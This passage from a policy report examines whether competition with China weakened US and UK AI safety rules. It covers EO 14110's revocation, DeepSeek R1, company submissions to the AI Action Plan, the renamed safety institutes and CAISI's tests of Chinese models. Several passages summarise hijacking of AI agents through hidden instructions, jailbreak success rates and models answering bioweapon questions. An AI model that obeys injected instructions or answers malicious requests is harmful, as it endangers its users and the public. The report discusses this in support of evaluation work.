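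Trump revoked the order in a document that also ended dozens of policies in fields where China hardly matters. This is the best evidence on whether he would have revoked the order without competition from China. He had also promised for more than a year to cancel it, so anyone who thinks China was decisive has to explain why he would otherwise have kept it.

On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), attributes the revocation to this second order, but the order itself already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The new order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed three presidential advisers to review everything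 that agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that obstructed the new policy. The advisers also had 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

In the new order, Trump described existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The fact sheet says that Biden's "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" threatened American technological leadership. Neither document mentions China. Fortune (2025) connects the language about human flourishing to Trump's campaign and Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI".

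The word "dominance" does not connect China with the duty to report safety tests. It does imply a rival, and Davis Polk reasonably read the order in the context of geopolitical competition.

### R1 as proof after the fact

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation. The political shock came a week later, on 27 January, when R1 caused American shares to lose more than $1 trillion in value (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries".

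David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, then posted that R1 showed Trump had been "right to rescind the Biden EO". Biden's order, he wrote, had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and he added "(Obviously not.)". Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quotes the post. Sacks was one of the three advisers in charge of the review, so the China argument came from an official with power over safety rules.

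R1 came too late to explain the revocation. Trump had promised the revocation in Iowa thirteen months before R1's public release, and the party platform was already six months old. Sacks claimed that R1 proved the decision right, not that it had motivated the decision.

Sacks's claim that Biden's order helped Chinese developers catch up is doubtful. DeepSeek's R1 was evidence that they were closer than many Americans had thought, but Sacks also needed evidence that the order had slowed American companies. A survey and a draft rule requiring 5,000 hours of work a year are unlikely to have done that. DeepSeek put R1's training cost below $6 million, excluding earlier research. An American company training a model on that budget would have been far below the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training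 run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million.

Trump was less alarmed than his adviser. When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he answered "No" and called the technology "a very good development" (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2025).

R1 could still have influenced the review, which was just beginning. Officials could have revived the reporting rule, and doing so would have been harder to defend after 27 January, but the rule's prospects were already poor because Republicans objected to its legal basis. Competition with China also did not permanently rule out similar measures. In June 2026, while the rivalry continued, Trump signed an order on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* observes that some of the order's tasks are similar to those in Biden's.

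### Whether China imposed similar restrictions

Sacks's "Obviously not" was wrong if he meant that Chinese developers were free of safety rules. Meyer replied at the time that China had recently adopted extensive ones. The most important were the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies put into effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. All providers must use lawfully obtained training data, protect users' personal information, and keep out content that Beijing forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system.

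| | Executive Order 14110 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Developing a very large model | Offering a service to the Chinese public |
| What the developer does | Reports its plans, security and test results | Completes a security assessment and registers its algorithm |
| Effect on release | No wait for approval | Release can wait on the assessment |
| Main concerns | Weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves | Forbidden content, personal data, discrimination |

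Sacks had a point in a narrower sense, because China had no close equivalent of the duty that Trump had just abolished. The Interim Measures exempt research and development that does not reach the public, so they did not require a Chinese company to tell the government about a training run or to test whether a model could help with biological weapons.

The Chinese rules, however, caused longer delays. Baidu had to wait months to release ERNIE Bot, while nothing in section 4.2 could have delayed the release of an American chatbot. A Chinese official in 2024 would have had better evidence than Sacks for the complaint that a government had hamstrung its own companies without asking whether its rival would do the same.

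### What changed for developers

The requirement to give the government safety test results lapsed at once. Davis Polk told its clients that the repeal had nullified it, and Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) described an immediate halt. The proposed quarterly reporting rule stopped because Trump froze all pending federal regulations on his first day, as new presidents generally do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* explains that the draft rule was among them.

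The freeze also covered a rule that would have helped the US government notice a Chinese developer training on American chips. Halting it fits poorly with the idea that the repeal was aimed at China. Biden's order had told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large, potentially dangerous model. The department proposed the rule in January 2024 but never finished it.

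Other parts of Biden's order survived. An industry lawyer told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that agencies had already completed many of the reports and recommendations, and that these were likely to stay in place unless replaced. The US AI Safety Institute, which was based on older Commerce Department powers, continued and was later renamed.

Two developers had signed voluntary agreements in 2024 that let the institute test their models before release. Sixteen companies had also made voluntary promises to Biden, covering matters such as independent security testing and information sharing. In January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said it "remains to be seen" whether the companies would keep these promises.

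The evidence since then suggests that some sharing continued and later spread to more companies. The institute has tested models since the Biden years, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the institute, renamed CAISI, had announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. But that total is cumulative, so it doesn't show how much any company shared in 2025, when the duty had ended and most of these agreements did not yet exist.

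Voluntary tests also do not replace everything the order required. They cover only the models a company chooses to submit, while the order required every company above its reporting threshold to tell the government about planned training before it began and about how well the company protected its model weights. The revocation ended the government's right to this information.

It is hard to establish whether any developer tested less as a result, because companies reported to the Commerce Department in confidence and outsiders cannot compare what the government received before and after January 2025. A large direct effect is unlikely, since the order never required anyone to run a test. A developer could already have cut its testing while the order was in force, though it would have had to report the more limited results to the government.

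## Developers' policy submissions after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out many intermediate steps before it answers a question. OpenAI had introduced models of this kind the previous September. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download it and build on it without paying.

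Much of the shock over R1 came from a cost figure of less than $6 million, which was for V3, the general model from which DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek counted about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's final training run and priced them at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. That total excluded earlier research, so a newcomer with $6 million could not have built R1.

American technology shares had risen on the expectation that better AI would need ever more chips and data centres. R1, a cheap rival to o1, cast doubt on that expectation and caused the trillion-dollar fall of 27 January. Officials in Washington worried instead that a Chinese company had come close to the best American models even though the US had restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. R1 "stoked fresh concerns in Washington about America's standing in the AI race", according to POLITICO Tech's *How should states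 regulate AI?*. Semafor reported that American startups were soon building on DeepSeek's model, which also disturbed officials.

In February the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments to help shape the administration's AI Action Plan, with a deadline of 15 March. Mintz (2025) put the total at 8,755 that month, and Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reported that the office published more than 10,000 in April.

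Companies knew what the White House wanted to hear. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes a White House statement that the plan would "prevent unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hindering private sector innovation". Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Officials had also made clear that beating China was a priority, as Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) noted two days before the deadline. A company that wanted lighter rules therefore had good reason to talk about China, whether or not it was worried about China. The submissions are better evidence of what companies wanted, and of what they thought would persuade this White House, than of what they believed.

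### OpenAI

OpenAI sent its proposals on 13 March under the name of Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Lehane (2025) warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He described R1's reasoning as "at best on par with several US models" and considered the release significant mainly as "a gauge of the state of this competition". He concluded that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

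These statements are consistent, because a model can be evidence that its maker has caught up fast even if it is no better than its rivals. But one release can't show that a lead is narrowing, because that takes a comparison over time. The Stanford figures on shrinking test-score gaps support Lehane's claim that the lead is narrowing. He gave no figures of his own and did not say how many months long the lead was.

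Lehane then argued that Beijing could marshal data, energy, talent and money quickly, and could pressure countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme to adopt Chinese AI. He said China would also benefit from what he called regulatory arbitrage, because American states were writing AI laws that they could enforce more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He made the same argument about copyright.

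This is the full China argument, made by the most prominent American developer and aimed partly at safety rules. Lehane had a point about enforcement, because a California court can fine OpenAI but can do little about a Chinese company whose model people have already downloaded. Whether this uneven enforcement helps China overtake the United States depends on how much the rules delay American developers. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, Lehane argued that the lead *L* was small but gave no value for the delay *d*, writing only that state laws "could impose burdensome compliance requirements".

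Lehane said that state legislators had introduced "781 and counting" bills that year, creating a patchwork that risked "bogging down innovation". The number covers everything "AI-related", and most bills in any legislature do not pass. He did not say how many of the 781 would have required a frontier developer to do any testing.

In place of state rules, OpenAI proposed a federal partnership under the Commerce Department, perhaps with a "reimagined" version of the US AI Safety Institute. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would:

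- learn about the risks and capabilities of new models, partly by setting up places to test them at secure federal sites;
- compare American models with foreign ones, and check the foreign ones for back doors;
- coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and guarding against national security risks;
- share classified intelligence and tools with the companies, and ease their way to government contracts;
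- shield participating companies from liability, including through preemption (the blocking of state law by federal law) of state rules on "frontier model security".

Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, California's testing bill. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it in September 2024, so OpenAI was asking for protection from the bill's successors. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so the White House could not have granted the central request by itself.

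Under these terms, a company could avoid mandatory state rules by joining a programme it was free to leave. Lehane did not name any test that a company would have to run or pass to qualify. The government would also get nothing new in return. Fortune (2025) noted that most of the top AI companies, including OpenAI, had already agreed under Biden to let the government test their models. The magazine also said that OpenAI had been "loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two ago".

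OpenAI's proposal would have preserved some federal testing when the administration might have ended it. But it would have weakened safety rules overall, because companies could have left the voluntary part whenever they chose and the compulsory part would have been gone.

According to OpenAI (2025), its proposals came from the Economic Blueprint it had published in January, except for the copyright proposals, which were "updates" to it. The Blueprint appeared a week before R1. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. An older worry about China may have influenced those positions, but OpenAI was already making its request before R1, so DeepSeek's success can only have given it a new reason.

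Lehane's starkest warning about China concerned copyright. If Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American companies could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic, thought it absurd to claim that paying for data would lose the race at once. Lehane also cited competition with China to argue for power lines, faster permits and government contracts. He used the rivalry as a general argument for OpenAI's programme, which included relief from safety rules.

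### Anthropic

A week before OpenAI's submission, Anthropic (2025) cited the same Chinese model as a reason for more government testing. Its researchers had asked R1 questions about biological weapons, and the model answered most of them, "even when formulated with a clearly malicious intent". Anthropic concluded that the US government needed to be able to evaluate any powerful new model quickly, whether foreign or American.

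Lehane, writing for OpenAI, said DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud, and he gave this as a reason for customers to avoid them. Anthropic cited the same weakness when it argued that the government should test models, including Anthropic's own.

The evidence in Anthropic's submission is thin, because the company did not report how many questions it had asked or how often its own models refused them. It also conceded that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities". A model can answer a question about anthrax without making anyone much more dangerous if it only gives facts found in a library book. Anthropic was worried about a later model that combined R1's willingness to answer with real expertise. It reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet already showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to help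 with parts of biological weapons development. This finding came from internal tests, and exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed it.

Anthropic's wording was stronger by June. In a written statement to a House committee on competition with China, its co-founder Jack Clark said that DeepSeek's and similar systems "exhibit the same risks" as American ones but lack the safeguards, and that most of the intervention he saw in them served to enforce Communist Party doctrine (Clark, 2025). Representative Haley Stevens then asked him in written questions what Congress should do to "require or incentivize safety evaluations of foreign AI systems" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Stevens treated fear of Chinese models as a reason for more testing, but only of foreign models.

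Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, create national security tests with developers, and hire people who could run them. It wrote that if evidence of critical national security risks emerged, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. It also wanted companies to disclose more about how they develop, test and secure their models, and to agree on a common standard for doing so. It did not ask for preemption of state AI laws.

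Anthropic proposed protecting the lead by slowing China down. It asked the government to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with existing export controls. Many other countries could buy up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted that limit lowered. It also proposed requiring countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, and restricting exports of some model weights.

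These requests suited Anthropic's business, since chip controls hurt its Chinese competitors and compulsory tests would cost it less than they would cost a rival that did not already run them. The requests would still have strengthened safety rules. Anthropic accepted that the United States was in a race with China and wrote of keeping America "dominant over China", but it reached the opposite conclusion from OpenAI about regulation.

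### Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) does not name DeepSeek and mentions China only in a passage on patents, where Google observed that the number of American patents going to Chinese holders had risen by more than 30 percent in a year. Google did write that "we are in a global AI competition" and that America's lead "is not assured".

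Even so, Google asked for much the same things as OpenAI. It wanted federal law to preempt state laws that affect frontier models, arguing that a fragmented system would slow development. It complained that policymakers had given "disproportionate attention to the risks". It said that developers should not be responsible when customers or users misuse a model, and it opposed any duty to disclose information that would reveal trade secrets or help attackers get around a model's protections. Google described model cards, its term for system cards, as "already an industry norm" and wanted governments to encourage their use.

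Google also asked the Commerce Department to create voluntary tests for major AI risks and develop safety benchmarks. It proposed "home government" testing, in which a developer works with its own government on a narrow set of security assessments and other countries accept the results. This could spare companies from repeating the same test in many countries, but it could also stop stricter countries from adding their own tests. Together, Google's requests would have weakened safety rules and supported voluntary testing.

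Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models for free, used competition with China to argue against possible new export controls on open models. In the submission it gave to Platformer, Meta argued that the United States could not beat China in AI without open models, and that export controls on them would let "Chinese companies like DeepSeek" set the standard on which the world builds. The request matters for safety because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. Platformer noted that Meta left out the reports of researchers using Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

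Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, also contributed to a submission defending open models. It argued that restricting them would weaken the United States without doing much to slow China, because Chinese developers were already building strong models. Even if that is right, restrictions might still keep dangerous capabilities from criminals or terrorists, which is a separate reason for having them.

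Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI companies. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) summarised its submission in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. They wrote that R1 had shown that "failing to prioritize competitiveness may slow American AI development" and let other nations catch up. R1 was evidence that a Chinese company had nearly caught up, but not that regulation was the cause. David Sacks's claim about Biden's order had the same weakness.

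a16z wanted the federal government to lead in regulating AI models, while states would continue to police harmful conduct within their borders. It also wanted lawmakers to "regulate harms, not AI model development". Under this principle, the law would punish someone who used AI to commit fraud like any other fraudster, but it would not tell developers how to build or test their models. This works fairly well for fraud, because courts can compensate the victim, but badly for a catastrophe, because a penalty afterwards comes too late. Of the five submissions, a16z's left the least room for compulsory testing before release.

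Ramaswamy and his colleagues also gave a reason for the same request that does not depend on competition with China. They argued that complicated rules help large American companies beat small ones, because startups may have no lawyer on staff.

Whether a company mentioned DeepSeek is a poor guide to what it asked for. Google wanted preemption and never named DeepSeek, while Anthropic emphasized R1 and asked for more tests. The companies' business interests predict their requests better. Meta, which gave models away, used R1 to argue for protecting open models, and a16z, which backs startups, used it to argue for sparing startups from paperwork.

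Word counts are also a poor guide to how the submissions treat safety. OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, discussed tests for biological and cyber risks under the heading of national security, presumably because all three had heard Vance's speech. Platformer reported that the word "safety" appeared only once in each of the OpenAI and Google submissions, but it appears three times in OpenAI's, including once in the name of the AI Safety Institute.

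### The July 2025 Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the plan as a set of nonbinding policy goals. Most of the plan's recommendations are tasks for federal agencies. The table compares the main requests with the plan's text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

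| Request | Who made it | Effect on safety rules | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preempt state rules on frontier models | OpenAI, Google, a16z | Weaker | No preemption, but pressure through federal funding |
| Support open models | Meta, a16z | Discourages new restrictions | Adopted |
| Build up government testing of models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Stronger, though voluntary for developers | Largely adopted |
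| Require developers to test if the evidence of danger warrants it | Anthropic | Stronger | Not adopted |
| Create a common standard for disclosing safety information | Anthropic | Stronger | Not adopted |
| Limit developers' liability | Google, OpenAI | Weaker | No general protection, but a review of past federal cases |
| Protect training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z | None | Not addressed |

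The administration told agencies that fund AI projects to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding where a state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. The plan also promised not to interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it did not define "prudent." These measures fell well short of what OpenAI and Google had asked for. Congress had just left preemption of state AI laws out of a large budget bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025) noted, and the fight over preemption continued.

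Meta fared better with the White House, which called open models valuable for innovation and research and said they had "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer. Semafor saw this as a change of direction, since the administration had earlier seemed likely to follow Biden in limiting American technology to contain China.

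The plan supports safety research more than its title suggests. It says that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes AI hard to trust where lives are at stake. It therefore recommends a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attack. CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until June, would help run it. Several agencies would also organise an event for academics to search AI systems for security flaws.

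A separate chapter covers evaluations. The Commerce Department was to publish guidance to help agencies test AI systems for their own purposes, and CAISI was to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. Other recommendations cover test sites, plans for responding to AI incidents, national security assessments and biosecurity. Regulators were to explore, "over time", using evaluations when they apply existing law. None of these recommendations requires a developer to test a model or delay one that fails.

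Some of CAISI's testing would examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, which concerns propaganda more than catastrophic harm. The administration also wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk. These passages reflect American politics more than competition with China.

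The plan argues against regulation on the grounds that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to "maintain global leadership in AI", and that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". That passage does not name China, but other parts of the plan do, for example when discussing the growth of China's electricity grid and its influence in international bodies. The rival in "Winning the Race", the phrase on the plan's cover, is also clearly China. But this general appeal to leadership does not identify which safety rule would help China or how, whereas OpenAI's submission had at least tried to.

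### Why a match does not prove influence

Anthropic welcomed the plan and said that many of its recommendations reflected the company's own submission. It added that strict export controls and transparency standards were still needed. OpenAI, Google and Meta could each have said something similar about some part of the plan.

Such matches prove little, because many others had asked for the same things. Among the submissions that Just Security compared, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also wanted preemption. The Center for Democracy & Technology and two security think tanks, CNAS and Georgetown's CSET, also supported open models, so the White House would have read plenty of arguments for openness even without Meta's submission.

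The government may also have influenced the companies. Trump ordered the removal of barriers to AI in January and Vance dismissed worries about safety in February, before the companies made their submissions in March. Lehane opened his submission with a quotation from Trump's order and later quoted Vance. If a company got what it asked for, the government may simply have been doing what it had already said it wanted to do.

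R1 could have influenced officials and developers independently. An official who saw American startups adopt a free Chinese model might have decided that the United States needed free models of its own, and Meta might have reached the same conclusion the same week. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) lists China's rapid progress among the reasons that policy moved from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". All three worked at a16z, which had wanted this shift, so their account is evidence of little beyond how the shift's supporters explained it.

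A mismatch between a company's submission and the final policy also doesn't prove that the company had no influence. In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, Lehane said the administration had been "incredibly accessible" for detailed conversations, and companies may have achieved more in those than in their written submissions. Better evidence of influence would be a request that only one company made, that officials had resisted before March, and that they adopted soon afterwards, citing the company's reasons. Support for open models comes closest, because Semafor had expected a more restrictive policy, but too many others had asked for it to credit any one company.

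The submissions show that leading companies used the China argument, or a vaguer version of it, to ask for lighter rules, but they don't show that anyone's safety practice became weaker. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not tell the White House that they would shorten their tests, relax their safeguards or publish less. That is only weak evidence that practice held, because a company would be unlikely to announce such cuts in a public letter asking for favourable policy. In March 2025, no state yet required frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, so preemption would have removed a duty they expected rather than one they already had.

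## The American and British AI safety institutes

Britain set up the first government-backed AI safety institute in November 2023, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The United States followed with one in the Commerce Department. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the American institute as an office for defining AI's risks and advising on how to reduce them. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model, so both depended on developers' consent.

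Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By the end of that year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American institute also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to study agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as reading a user's email. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The institute concluded that tests for hijacking have to adapt, because a system that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

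### The Paris summit

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the third in a series of government summits on AI. It named the event the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called the first one the AI Safety Summit. President Macron wanted to talk about investment and opportunity, and he announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. He had settled on this theme before the American vice president spoke, so American fear of China is a poor explanation for the summit's turn away from safety.

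In his speech on 11 February, JD Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities as American leadership, light regulation, freedom from ideological bias, and growth that benefits workers. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes his warning that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". His main examples of such regulation were European laws on online content and data protection. He added that this "doesn't mean" that all concerns about safety "go out the window", a caveat that Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) quotes with approval.

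Vance brought up authoritarian states separately from his complaints about rules. He told other governments that buying cheap technology from such states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported, and he promised to stop hostile governments from stealing AI and turning it into a weapon. CSIS took this as an allusion to China. But Vance did not argue that safety rules were helping China catch up, as the case for weakening them because of China would require. His complaints about rules were about their effect on American companies in Europe.

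The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which 61 countries and regional blocs signed, including China. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral institutions, diversity and the environment. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, a British spokesman said the declaration did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", and he replied "This isn't about the US" when journalists suggested that Britain was following Washington.

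The refusal to sign did little harm to safety. The signatories promised to widen access to AI, study its effect on jobs and talk more about its environmental impact, but they did not require developers to do any testing. The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, had urged countries not to sign because it found the text too vague. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

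### Two new names

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed his country's institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name "brings us into line with what most people would expect" of such a body. He mentioned DeepSeek once, as an example of how suddenly new technology can arrive, and called on democracies to maintain their leadership in AI, but he did not name China.

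Kyle saw foreign models as a reason for more testing. He told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed, because "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from", though he said Britain would share the results only with its allies. The institute would keep studying whether AI could undermine human control, and he called the loss of that control "catastrophic". It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department dealt with those subjects.

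In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both had an interest in making the change sound small. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute saw a larger change. It took the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI, and it considered AI models too insecure for those uses.

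On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint is odd because the institute issued no binding rules and tested models only with their makers' permission. It makes more sense as part of the administration's objections to government work on misinformation and bias.

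Lutnick didn't name China either, but he plainly had it in mind in several of the tasks he listed. CAISI was to assess "adversary AI systems", track how widely people used foreign models, and look for back doors in them.

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Any focus on bias and freedom of speech | The word "safety"; Lutnick listed no task as abolished |
| Kept | Tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks; research on loss of human control | Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks; guidance for industry |
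| Added or given new emphasis | A criminal misuse team; closer work with the defence laboratory; tests of models from any country | Assessment of adversaries' models; opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology |

Lutnick's list omits loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its operators. He told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which could have excluded this danger because nobody had yet demonstrated it. Seven weeks later, the Action Plan gave CAISI a part in research on controlling AI systems, so any such exclusion was short-lived. The plan also gave CAISI the task of helping to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

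Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from reducing long-term risks to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* included a statement from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Lutnick's rhetoric is good evidence for Carvao's reading, but the list of tasks fits the campaigners' reading better and is a better guide to what CAISI's staff would be doing.

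The official reasons in the two cases don't fit the argument that competition with China justifies weaker safety practice. Neither minister said that safety work was helping China, and both had other motives for the parts they cut. CSIS reported that rumours that the American institute would lose the word "safety" from its name were already circulating in Paris in February, less than a month after Trump ordered agencies to remove "engineered social agendas" from AI policy.

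### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

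- **Hijacking.** Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.
- **Malicious requests.** With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8 percent.
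- **Capability.** The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20 percent more of them.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini.

CAISI also counted how often each model repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and DeepSeek's did so four times as often.

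Some readers took the report as proof that DeepSeek's models were spying on their users. Hartford objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI had found no back door or malicious code in them. He was right about the evidence, but his objection applies more to the online alarm than to the tests, because a model that follows instructions in an attacker's email is dangerous to its user even if its maker intended no harm.

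The evaluation's design has other weaknesses. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded models on its own machines, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes, so the results leave out any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 can be reached only through their makers' systems, which may include such filters. Part of the gap may therefore come from filters rather than the models themselves, although including gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, makes the comparison fairer. The figure of 12 is a ratio, so it would be the same whether hijacking succeeded in 12 percent of attempts on DeepSeek's models and 1 percent on the American ones, or in 60 percent and 5 percent. The cost result depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison.

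Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", which is more than tests of three models from one company can show. Still, the administration had published an evaluation of safeguards, even though its vice president had mocked hand-wringing about safety. The rivalry with China gave officials a reason to measure safeguards they might otherwise have ignored.

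### Later tests of Chinese models

The next reports were more careful. In December 2025 CAISI (2025) assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The published scores are more uneven, with the two models tied at 40 percent on one cyber benchmark and Kimi ahead by 50.5 percent to 36.7 percent on another. In a mathematics competition Kimi scored 93.1 percent, slightly above GPT-5.

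For DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026, CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick those that made American models look good. It also explained how it turns scores into months. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has a capability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = *σ*(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*),

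where *σ* is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, and then looks for the date at which the best American models had the capability that the Chinese model has now.

On the published scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it had appeared only two months behind. CAISI found the Chinese model cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, the opposite of its DeepSeek result in September.

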